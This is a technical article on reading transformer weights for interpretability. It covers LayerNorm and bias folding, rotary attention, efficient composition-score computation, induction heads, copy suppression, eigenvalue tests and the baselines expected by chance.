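A head's value bias b_V can be folded into the output bias. Each position's attention weights sum to 1, so b_V adds the constant W_O b_V to the head's output whatever the attention pattern. TransformerLens has an option that does this.

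Biases on queries and keys need more care. With them, the score becomes

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ b_K.

The last two terms are the same for every key position j, so they cancel in the softmax. The second term remains, and it raises the scores of some key positions relative to others by the same amount for every query. W_QK does not include this term, so explaining a whole attention pattern requires adding it to the product.

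### Layer normalisation

Each time a layer of GPT-2 reads the stream, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ(x). It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned vector β. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the learned multipliers and P the matrix that subtracts the mean. A reader with input matrix W then receives

W LN(x) = (1/σ(x)) (W D P) x + Wβ.

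Folding replaces W with W D P and adds Wβ to the bias. The multipliers in D change which directions a component reads. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the reader (1, −1, 0) had a product of 0 with the writer (1, 1, 0). With multipliers of 2, 1 and 1, the folded reader is (5/3, −4/3, −1/3), and its product with the same writer is 1/3.

Subtracting the mean removes the direction of the stream in which all coordinates are equal. Wang also removes that direction from the writers. This does not change any product with a folded reader, but it does change the writers' norms, and the composition score divides by those norms. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, does not subtract the mean, so only D folds in and the writers should stay as they are.

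Earlier versions of TransformerLens folded and centred the weights by default, but version 3.0 loads them raw unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, raw weights give wrong results when splitting the logits into contributions from separate components. Old code moved to the new loader can therefore run without an error but compute different products.

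The factor 1/σ(x) cannot be folded into the weights, because it depends on everything in the stream at that position. If a writer contributes 2 to a reader's input before the division, the reader receives 0.5 where σ is 4 and 0.4 where σ is 5. Another component can therefore shrink this contribution just by increasing σ.

Each time a component reads from the residual stream, normalisation scales the outputs of all writers by the same factor. Wang concludes that this factor does not affect the ranking of links into a given reader, but that the strength of a longer path is uncertain at every step. A path through a virtual head of order two passes through three normalisations, one before each head and one before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are therefore hard to compare. For a particular text, a researcher can make the expansion exact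 again by recording the scales and attention patterns and holding both fixed.

Another option is to remove the normalisation from the model. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) extended a method for doing this to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The method replaces σ(x) with a fixed number and trains the model further so that it adapts. The products then need no correction for scale, but they describe the retrained model, whose weights may differ from the original's in other ways.

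### Position in the products

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding before the first layer. A path can therefore start at a position as well as at a token. For paths that start at a position, the product uses W_P, the matrix of these position vectors, in place of W_E.

Many newer models, including Llama and Pythia, use rotary position encoding, which puts nothing into the stream. Instead, it groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions, so the score is

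x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j−i) W_K x_j.

The rotation R is between the two factors of the QK circuit, so generally no single matrix represents the circuit at all positions, as *BELT* (2026) notes. There is one matrix for each distance. The OV circuit has no such rotation, and *RoVE* (2026) calls it "position-blind". Rotary encoding therefore changes Q- and K-composition but leaves V-composition and paths to the logits unchanged.

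Rotation can change the score substantially. The fastest pair of coordinates usually turns by one radian per position. If a query and a key each have length 1 in that pair and point the same way before rotation, that pair's contribution to the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.99 at distance three. The slowest pairs barely turn over the same distances.

A common shortcut is to omit the rotation, which is equivalent to setting the distance to zero. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a single QK matrix for each head, even in rotary models such as Llama2-7B. The formulas of Wang and of Li and colleagues also omit the rotation. Their Q- and K-composition scores for rotary models are exact only when a position attends to itself, but most heads of interest attend to other positions. The error is probably smaller for Pythia, which rotates only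 a quarter of each head's coordinates, than for Llama, which rotates them all.

A researcher can cover every distance without storing a matrix for each. If θ_t is the angle by which pair t turns per position, then

W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K = Σ_t [cos(δθ_t) M_t + sin(δθ_t) N_t],

where M_t and N_t are fixed matrices of rank at most 2. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) splits the score by frequency in this way. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, so 128 fixed matrices give its QK circuit at any distance.

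### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory when the model runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight pairs of key and value matrices, each serving four query heads. Every query head has its own W_Q and W_O, so there are still 32 QK circuits and 32 OV circuits per layer. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) adds that the rotary matrices are the same for all heads, so sharing does not complicate the rotation.

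In practice, the risk is an indexing mistake. Counting from zero, query heads 0 to 3 use the first key matrix, heads 4 to 7 use the second, and so on. If the code instead cycles through the eight key matrices, it pairs most query heads with the wrong keys, again without an error message.

Sharing also makes some products similar. Li and colleagues compared the incoming K-composition strengths of query heads in the same group and found an average cosine similarity of 0.997, which they expected because these heads share a key matrix. Four strong links into one group are therefore much weaker evidence than four strong links into unrelated heads.

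### Multiplying through the narrowest point

The usual measure of a link's strength is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, this norm can be computed from 64×64 matrices, because the signal passes through only 64 coordinates inside each head. Building both circuits in full and multiplying them instead takes 768³, or about 450 million, multiplications for each pair of heads.

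Written out in full, the product is

M = W_Q(r)ᵀ W_K(r) W_O(w) W_V(w) = W_Q(r)ᵀ X W_V(w),

where X = W_K(r) W_O(w) is 64 by 64. The squared Frobenius norm equals the trace of MᵀM, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace does not change when the first matrix of a product moves to the end, so W_Vᵀ can move from the front to the back:

‖M‖² = tr(W_Vᵀ Xᵀ W_Q W_Qᵀ X W_V) = tr(Xᵀ G_Q X G_V).

Here G_Q = W_Q W_Qᵀ and G_V = W_V W_Vᵀ. Both are 64 by 64, and a program computes them once per head and reuses them for every pair. The other two kinds of composition follow the same pattern, with G_K = W_K W_Kᵀ and G_O = W_Oᵀ W_O:

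| Product | X | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_K(r) W_O(w) | tr(Xᵀ G_Q X G_V) |
| Q-composition | W_Q(r) W_O(w) | tr(Xᵀ G_K X G_V) |
| V-composition | W_V(r) W_O(w) | tr(Xᵀ G_O X G_V) |

In each row, G_V belongs to the earlier head and the other G to the later one. The result is exact apart from rounding. For a rotary model, inserting R into X gives the norm at a chosen distance.

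Building X is now the step that takes the most computation, at 768 × 64², or about 3 million, multiplications per pair. This is a reduction by a factor of (768/64)² = 144. For Pythia-6.9B, with a stream of 4,096 coordinates and heads of width 128, the factor is 1,024. Wang estimates that the head-to-head calculation for this model falls from about 10¹⁷ operations to 2 × 10¹⁴. It took 14 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and the whole map, with 1.3 × 10¹¹ links between neurons, took 11 minutes.

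Memory is as much an obstacle as time. Storing the full QK and OV circuits of Pythia-6.9B would take 137 GB, and Wang's graphics card had 32 GB. Li and colleagues estimated that one set of these matrices for Llama-3.1-8B would take about 67 GB, and they reduced the requirement about a thousandfold with the same trace identity. Their complete analysis still needed 18 to 20 GB because it also involved running the model on text.

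### The Frobenius-norm bug

The same kind of shortcut led to an error in the paper that introduced virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues had written a library for long products of low-rank matrices, which saved time by reordering the matrices. This works for the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves), because they are the same for AB and BA. But the library also reordered matrices when computing the Frobenius norm, which can differ between AB and BA.

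If A = [[1,0],[0,0]] and B = [[0,1],[0,0]], then AB = [[0,1],[0,0]], which has norm 1, but BA is the zero matrix. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, so comparing their traces or eigenvalues would not reveal the difference.

The low-rank method above also moves a matrix from one end of a product to the other, but it does so inside the trace of MᵀM. The library moved a factor within M itself, before taking the norm. For K-composition, it should have computed

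‖W_Q(r)ᵀ W_K(r) W_O(w) W_V(w)‖,

but one of the expressions it used was

‖W_K(r) W_O(w) W_V(w) W_Q(r)ᵀ‖.

The second expression contains the product W_V(w) W_Q(r)ᵀ, which compares what the earlier head reads for its values with what the later head reads for its queries. The expression is large only if these overlap and the earlier head's output also reaches the later head's keys.

By chance, the faulty measure picked out a well-known mechanism. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To do this, it compares the current token with information that a previous-token head has moved one position forward, so the two heads need to read similar information. The measure therefore responded strongly to this pair and filtered out other kinds of composition.

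The bug affected one diagram, which showed how the heads of a two-layer model compose. In the original version, the only significant composition was K-composition with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. That link is just as important in the corrected version, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains more composition than they had thought. Most notably, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of induction heads still holds, except for the claim that they depend on only one earlier head.

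### Token-to-token matrices

Extending a circuit to the vocabulary at both ends makes it readable but very large. With 50,000 tokens, W_U W_OV W_E has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 GB at four bytes each, for a single head. Elhage and colleagues recommend never building it. They split the chain at its narrowest point and keep two factors, here

W_U W_O (50,000 by 64) and W_V W_E (64 by 50,000).

Together these have 6.4 million entries, and they answer most questions directly:

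- A single entry, the effect of one source token on one output token, is a dot product of 64 numbers.
- A full column, the effect of one source token on every logit, takes 3.2 million multiplications.
- To find the largest entries, a program computes a block of columns, keeps the highest values and discards the rest. A block of 1,000 columns takes about 200 MB.
- The non-zero eigenvalues are those of the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, because reordering is valid for eigenvalues.

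Token-to-token attention scores work the same way, with W_Q W_E and W_K W_E as the factors. The direct path W_U W_E is less compact because its smallest dimension is the width of the residual stream, so in GPT-2 small its two factors together have about 77 million entries.

### Checking against the model

The forward pass independently tests the first three steps. The researcher runs the model on a text, records the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and each component's output, and then rebuilds a quantity that the model also computed. For a later head, the folded reading matrix times the sum of everything written so far, scaled and with its bias added, should equal the recorded query, key or value. The queries and keys should then reproduce the attention scores. A swapped transpose, a missing γ or a misplaced rotation causes a mismatch. The researcher can even add up all 169 paths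 in a two-layer attention-only model and compare the total with the logits, but has to check a deeper model one link at a time.

The expected mismatch depends on the number format. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* rebuilt rotary scores to within 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. Lower precision could hide a small systematic error, so running the test in 32 bits is safer.

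Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs (experts), are harder to match. A rounding error can change which experts are chosen, and this changes the output much more than the error alone would. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits typically deviate by about 0.002 at half precision, and suggests leaving the weights unprocessed to reduce the deviation.

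Agreement with the forward pass does not show that the norms are right, because the model never computes them, so this test would have missed Elhage and colleagues' bug. Checking the norms requires comparing them with the slow method's results on a model small enough to allow it. Li and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small and found a median relative difference of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ between the two methods. The low-rank method was 30 times faster.

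## Reading token relationships that no single matrix shows

Multiplying an attention head's circuits out to the vocabulary gives tables whose rows and columns are tokens. In a one-layer model, these tables show most of what a head does. In deeper models, a head's own tables can show no relation between tokens even when the model depends on that head, because the relation appears only in a longer product that includes an earlier head's matrices.

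### Tables for a single head

Each head in a one-layer attention-only model has two token-by-token tables. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score between the current token and an earlier source token, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the source token's effect on the logit of each possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues read the two tables together as skip-trigrams, entries of the form "source … current, next". One of their examples is "Israel … K, nes". If "Israel" has occurred and the current token is "K", the head raises the logit of "nes", continuing "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other entries reflect how a tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

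In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads mainly copy, meaning that they raise the logit of the source token or of similar tokens. These heads attend strongly to a source token only where it could plausibly come next.

The two tables share the source token but are otherwise separate, and this causes a characteristic error. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". For this, "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Suppose each current token gives "keep" half of its attention, and the second table has an entry of 4 for each next token. The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

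| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| **"in"** | 2 | 2 |
| **"at"** | 2 | 2 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". For a fixed source token, the head's effect is always a rank-one matrix, a column of attention shares times a row of logit effects. The desired table, with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, has rank two. A second head or the direct path could correct the error, for example if "in" lowered the logit of "bay" whatever came before. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models, but they did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy.

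A skip-trigram's effect also depends on the rest of the text, because source tokens compete for attention. Suppose that when the current token is Q, a head gives token C an attention score of 0 and token B a score of 10, and that B's OV column is all zeros. The head copies from C when B is absent and does almost nothing when B is present.

Two heads of this kind can compute something that no list of skip-trigrams can. Suppose T should follow "A C Q" and "B D Q", while F should follow "A D Q" and "B C Q". In such a list, the source tokens A, B, C and D add fixed amounts a, b, c and d to T's score relative to F's. The first two texts require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d must be positive. The other two require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative. A one-layer model avoids this contradiction because A or B determines which head can attend to C or D. The two tables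 correctly give the attention scores and the effect of a given amount of attention, but combining them into skip-trigrams is an approximation.

### A match that appears only in the product

A small two-layer model shows how a relation can be missing from every single-head table. It has four tokens: a start marker S and the words A, B and C. The stream has eight coordinates, divided into a top half and a bottom half of four each. The embedding writes each token to its own coordinate in the top half, and the unembedding reads the top half. In blocks of four by four, with I for the identity matrix,

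W_E = [I; 0] and W_U = [I, 0],

where the semicolon separates the upper block from the lower one.

The head in layer 1 attends to the previous position and copies the top half of what it finds there into the bottom half of the current position. The head in layer 2 compares the top half of the query position with the bottom half of the key position. Their matrices are

W_OV(1) = [[0, 0], [I, 0]] and W_QK(2) = [[0, I], [0, 0]].

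The second head's own token table is

W_Eᵀ W_QK(2) W_E = 0,

because the embedding leaves the bottom half empty. Judged by this table alone, the head treats every pair of tokens alike. The path through the earlier head gives

W_Eᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) W_E = I.

Each token now matches only itself. This is K-composition with a previous-token head, so the later head matches the current token against the token just before the source position. The other three terms of the expanded score are zero in this model, so the identity matrix accounts for the whole score.

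On the text "S A B C A", the streams after layer 1 and the scores from the last position are:

| Position | Top half | Bottom half | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | 0 |
| 2 | A | S | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |

(The first position has no predecessor, so the head attends to that position itself.) The query at position 5 is A, and only position 3 has A in its bottom half. A score of 1 against four zeros gives position 3 40% of the attention, but with QK weights ten times as large it gets 99.98%. Suppose the second head's OV circuit copies the top half of whatever the head attends to, multiplied by five. Position 5 then holds about 5 units of B and 1 unit of A from its own embedding. The logits are 5 for B, 1 for A and almost 0 for the others, so the model predicts B with a probability of about 97%. It has continued "A B … A" with B, which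 makes the second head an induction head.

Without the first head, all the scores are zero and every position gets 20% of the attention. The logits become 3 for A and 1 for each of the other tokens, so the model predicts A. The second head's OV table is the same in both cases. It shows that the head copies tokens, but not which tokens it will copy.

The weights contain no specific association between A and B, and the same matrices continue "S B A C B" with A. A skip-trigram, by contrast, stores a fact about specific tokens. Elhage and colleagues used this difference to test the induction heads in their trained two-layer model. They ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together are useless. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

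### The eigenvalue test

A trained model with 50,000 tokens will not contain a clean identity matrix, so Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to summarise how closely a table resembles one. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens, such as a word with its different capitalisations, or all plural words. A positive eigenvalue means that this combination raises its own logits. In a table of attention scores, a positive eigenvalue means that the combination matches itself. The eigenvalues in the four-token model are all positive, with a value of 5 for the copying table and 1 for the matching table.

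A random matrix has positive and negative eigenvalues equally often, and many are complex numbers. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, summarises the balance as

Σ λ / Σ |λ|,

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative and near 0 for a random matrix.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues calculated eigenvalue positivity for each head's OV table and for its score table through the previous-token head. All the induction heads were near the positive extreme on both measures, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but selecting them this way does not guarantee the result. K-composition is measured by a norm, which has no sign, and a large norm does not make eigenvalues positive.

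The test has to use the whole path. In the four-token model, all the eigenvalues of W_QK(2) alone are zero, even though the head matches tokens perfectly through the earlier head.

Another tempting choice is the symmetric part of W_QK, the average of the matrix and its transpose, because its eigenvalues are always real. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that the signs of these eigenvalues are nearly always fixed in advance. The reason is visible in the score that a stream vector x gets with itself:

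xᵀ W_QK x = (W_Q x)·(W_K x) = ¼|W_Q x + W_K x|² − ¼|W_Q x − W_K x|².

A head of width 64 contributes 64 positive squares and 64 negative ones, so the symmetric part has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, provided the query and key matrices together read 128 independent directions. O'Desky found this even split in all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models. An earlier researcher had counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest of one GPT-2 head and proposed that they cause the head's tendency to suppress tokens. Because every head has the even split, it cannot explain what one head does, although the sizes of the eigenvalues might.

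Even on the right matrix, positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. Take an OV table for two tokens, with source tokens as columns:

[[5, 4], [−2, −1]].

Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the summary has its maximum value of 1, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the first token's logit by 4. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 4 here, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also considered checking the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's logit. These measures gave similar results in their models. They settled on eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but warned that copying has no agreed definition. In slightly larger models, for example, they often saw heads that copy gender, number and tense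 from nearby words without copying the words themselves.

### Induction circuits in trained models

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a counterpart of the four-token example in a trained transformer. The transformer had two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers. Each input listed items with their labels, then repeated one item, and the model had to give that item's label. Because there were only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could display every relevant product in full.

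They did not use the coordinates of the stream as axes. Instead, they used the directions in which the model writes tokens and positions: the embeddings themselves, the embeddings after passing through the first head, those after passing through the second, and those after passing through both. Each layer then had one dominant block with a single bright line:

- In layer 1, the line lies just below the diagonal of the position-to-position block, so each position attends to the one before it.
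- In layer 2, it lies on the diagonal of the block that compares the current token with tokens retrieved by the first head.
- In the output matrix, it lies on the diagonal of the block for tokens retrieved by the second head.

The tables also contain some noise, which Muşat and colleagues attribute to random initialisation and training. The tables are enough to calculate the scores and outputs for any input, so they describe the whole model and not just selected examples.

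To explain why training leads to this structure, Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified model that stores each layer's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the stream. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the size of an item vector. They proved that the weights can vary in only 19 independent ways during training if all the weights start at zero, each update averages over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to its item, one matches the query item with retrieved items, and one outputs the retrieved label. A model in which only these three could change learned the task slightly faster. The proof covers a simplified architecture and a synthetic task, so it shows how the structure can arise, but not that language models acquire it the same way.

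Models trained on natural text can learn a more complicated version. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. All masked positions have the same embedding, so a head cannot use it to select which tokens to attend to. In six trained models, one first-layer head writes the left neighbour into each position and another writes the right neighbour. Later heads match these neighbours with those of an earlier or later copy.

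Catruna and Radoi first removed the models' layer normalisation, much as Baroni and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, so that they could split the attention scores into terms. In the induction heads they examined, the largest term has the same first-layer head on both sides. With that head's OV circuit, the corresponding table is

W_Eᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E.

Wang's map of GPT-2 small does not list this two-sided term separately. Leaving the term out would hide the actual match, although the map would still show that the two heads compose.

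In one two-layer model, repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token by 3.59 on average. Removing the first-layer heads confirmed that they contribute to this gain, which fell by 2.10 without the left-neighbour head and by 2.11 without the right-neighbour head.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also provides evidence from the Pythia models, which are ordinary language models with MLP layers. It identifies heads by their attention patterns and reports that heads with the induction pattern have stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do. This supports the link between the two kinds of head, but a composition score cannot show that the product matches each token with itself.

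### Two heads that find the other name

A single layer can implement some relations that seem to need composition. In indirect object identification, a standard test in interpretability research, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work found that GPT-2 small does this task with a circuit of several stages of attention heads.

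Adhikari trained attention-only models on a symbolic version with six names. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must give the other name. There are 60 such sequences. A one-layer model with a single head assigned about 50% probability to each of the two names. With two heads of width four and the same number of parameters, the model got every sequence right.

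One head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's pointed mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's. Adding the two outputs strengthens the correct name and roughly cancels the incorrect one.

The eigenvalues are harder to interpret. In the second head's table of attention scores, the largest eigenvalue in size is −17.5, and the summary of positivity is −0.65. Adhikari interprets this as strong suppression and says the head picks out the name that is not repeated. But in a one-layer model, the score from the answer marker to a name depends only on that name and its position. The third name therefore cannot affect how a head divides its attention between the first two, so the head cannot pick out the unrepeated name this way.

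Only the answer marker's row of the score table affects the answer, yet the eigenvalues depend on the whole table. If all the other rows were zero, the only possible nonzero eigenvalue would be the marker's score with itself. A large negative eigenvalue might therefore mean little more than that the marker does not attend to itself. A simpler explanation that fits the measurements is that one head adds the first two names, while the other attends mainly to the third and subtracts it. When Adhikari gave all names the same embedding, the second head did attend mainly to the third position.

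Adhikari found composition when using two layers with one head each. Subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. The same subtraction lowered accuracy by 93.33% for the values and by 26.67% for the keys. V-composition was essential here, although virtual heads contributed little in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer language model. The importance of each kind of composition depends on the task as well as the number of layers.

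### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used token tables to explain most of what one head does in a full language model, GPT-2 small. The head is number 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

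The embedding matrix is a poor starting point for these tables. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and later layers seem to get a token's identity mainly from the output of the first MLP layer. McDougall and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream after that layer. On 3,000 documents, the average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

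They therefore replaced W_E with an "effective embedding", MLP₀(W_E), by passing each token through the first MLP layer with attention switched off. The MLP is nonlinear, so the tables are not pure products of weight matrices, but they still don't depend on the text, because each column starts from a single token. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) makes the same substitution in another model and reports better results than with the raw embedding. With the effective embedding, one head in that model turned out to map objects to their broader categories.

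With the effective embedding, the head's OV table is

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E).

For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. By chance, this would be true of about 0.02% of tokens. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

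The attention scores connect two different representations of a token. The query contains a prediction, which earlier components write in the direction of the token's unembedding vector. The key contains a token from the text. The appropriate table is therefore

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E),

with W_U supplying the query for each predicted token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head attends to the token that the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues also put the effective embedding on both sides, and the diagonal entries then stood out much less. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the head just matches identical tokens.

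The same method can show how one head influences another. GPT-2 small has several heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task, called name movers. For a name mover and a later head, McDougall and colleagues calculated the Q-composition table

MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E).

The copy-suppressing heads attend more to a name when a name mover copies it, while certain backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers does less damage than expected, partly because the suppressing heads then have less to suppress and the backup heads start to copy the name themselves. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

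McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else from the head's direct effect on the output. The remainder preserved 76.9% of that effect, measured by the change in the model's predictions. But their filter used the model's actual predictions to decide which tokens the head should attend to, so this figure does not test the attention table alone. When they calculated attention only from the part of the stream along each token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25%. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised this to 61%. The table correctly identifies which token the head attends to under idealised conditions, but much of the signal that controls its attention lies in other directions.

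### How a reading goes wrong

The largest entries in a table look impressive even when they mean nothing. If the 2.5 billion entries of an OV table for GPT-2 small were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the largest would still be about six standard deviations above the mean, and a reader could often invent a reason why its two tokens belong together. Large entries in trained models can also be useless, like the one linking "IN" to "utions".

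A small selection of tokens can mislead in the same way. Catruna and Radoi found a clear diagonal in an induction head's OV table for 26 tokens, which on its own would suggest almost perfect copying. But over the whole vocabulary, the copied token received the largest increase for only about one token in five. The head may still copy well enough to help, since attention to the right position and contributions from other heads also matter. A percentage over the full vocabulary, compared with chance, is much stronger evidence than any list of examples.

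Individual matrix entries are ambiguous when tokens often occur together. Suppose "United" and "Kingdom" always appeared together in the training text and a head gave them equal attention. Effects of 3 and 0 on a next token's logit would then lead to the same predictions as effects of 5 and −2. Training would not favor the first pair, so the −2 does not show that "Kingdom" is evidence against that token. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that one head may have a weight of zero for a useful relation because another head already supplies it.

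Sorting a whole table of attention scores by size can mislead, because softmax compares scores only within one row, that is, for one current token. In a text with two source positions, a current token that gives them scores of 10 and 9 puts 73% of its attention on the first, while one that gives them scores of 2 and 0 puts 88% there. Sorting by size would put the first token's row on top, although the second's is more selective. Subtracting each row's average removes offsets between rows that have no effect on attention, but it does not show which source tokens will compete in a text. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

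Scores from different heads are not directly comparable either, since each head has its own softmax. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues standardise the scores separately for each head in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer into many simple parts, each of which can span several heads. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

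A single pair of parts, one for queries and one for keys, increased attention to recent tokens in several second-layer heads, including one that looked like a typical previous-token head. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. A table for the most obvious head would have shown only part of the mechanism, and removing that head would have left the rest in place.

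## Screening pairs of heads from the weights alone

Before reading a token table, a researcher has to choose which heads to multiply. GPT-2 small has 28,512 links between heads, each with its own matrix, which is too many to inspect by eye. Researchers usually start by reducing each matrix to one number, the composition score, and look closely only at the links with the highest scores. This ranking uses only the weights, so it needs no text. Its usefulness depends heavily on the baseline the scores are compared with.

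### The composition score

Let W be the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which a later one reads. For two heads, RW is the Q-, K- or V-composition product, with the earlier head's OV circuit as W. The score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced and Wang calls the coupling coefficient, is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where all the norms are Frobenius norms. Dividing by the norms of the two factors means that doubling every weight in a head leaves its scores unchanged. Without this step, layers with large weights would dominate the ranking. In GPT-2 small, for example, the norms of the QK circuits are large in the first layer and shrink with depth, while those of the OV circuits grow, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) show in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

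The singular value decomposition makes the meaning of C clearer. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction with a certain strength, called a singular value:

W = Σ_l s_l a_l b_lᵀ and R = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

The writer writes along the directions a_l and the reader reads along the directions v_k. Within each family (the a's, the b's, the u's and the v's), the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying the two sums gives

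RW = Σ_k Σ_l σ_k s_l (v_k · a_l) u_k b_lᵀ.

The dot product v_k · a_l is the cosine of the angle θ_kl between the two directions. Because the u's and b's are perpendicular, the squared norm of RW is the sum of the squared coefficients. The squared norms of R and W are the sums of their squared singular values, so

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl,

where p_k = σ_k² / Σσ² is the share of the reader's squared strength in direction k, and q_l is the corresponding share for the writer. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer writes.

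Suppose a stream has three coordinates, and a writer writes along the first axis with strength 3 and along the second with strength 1. Its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A reader that reads the first axis with strength 3 and the third with strength 1 has C² = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so C = 0.9. Another reader reads the second axis with strength 1 and the third with strength 3, so it has C² = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and C = 0.1. Each reader shares exactly one axis with the writer, but only the first reads the axis along which the writer writes most strongly.

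C can reach 1 only if both matrices have a single direction and the two directions coincide. If two heads use the same 64 directions with equal strength, their overlap is complete, but C² is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, so C is only 0.125. C therefore increases with concentration in a few directions as well as with overlap.

### The level expected by chance

Even if a head's output directions were randomly rotated, some overlap with a later head would remain. The squared cosines between any direction and the d axes of the residual stream add up to 1, so the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so its expected value under a random rotation is also exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values of the two matrices.

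The score expected by chance is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, and about 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096. A score of 0.025 is therefore below chance in GPT-2 small but above it in Pythia-6.9B.

The mean alone is not enough, because C² varies more for some pairs than for others. Wang derives the exact variance under random rotation. In terms of the shares, it is

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σp_k² − 1/d) × (Σq_l² − 1/d).

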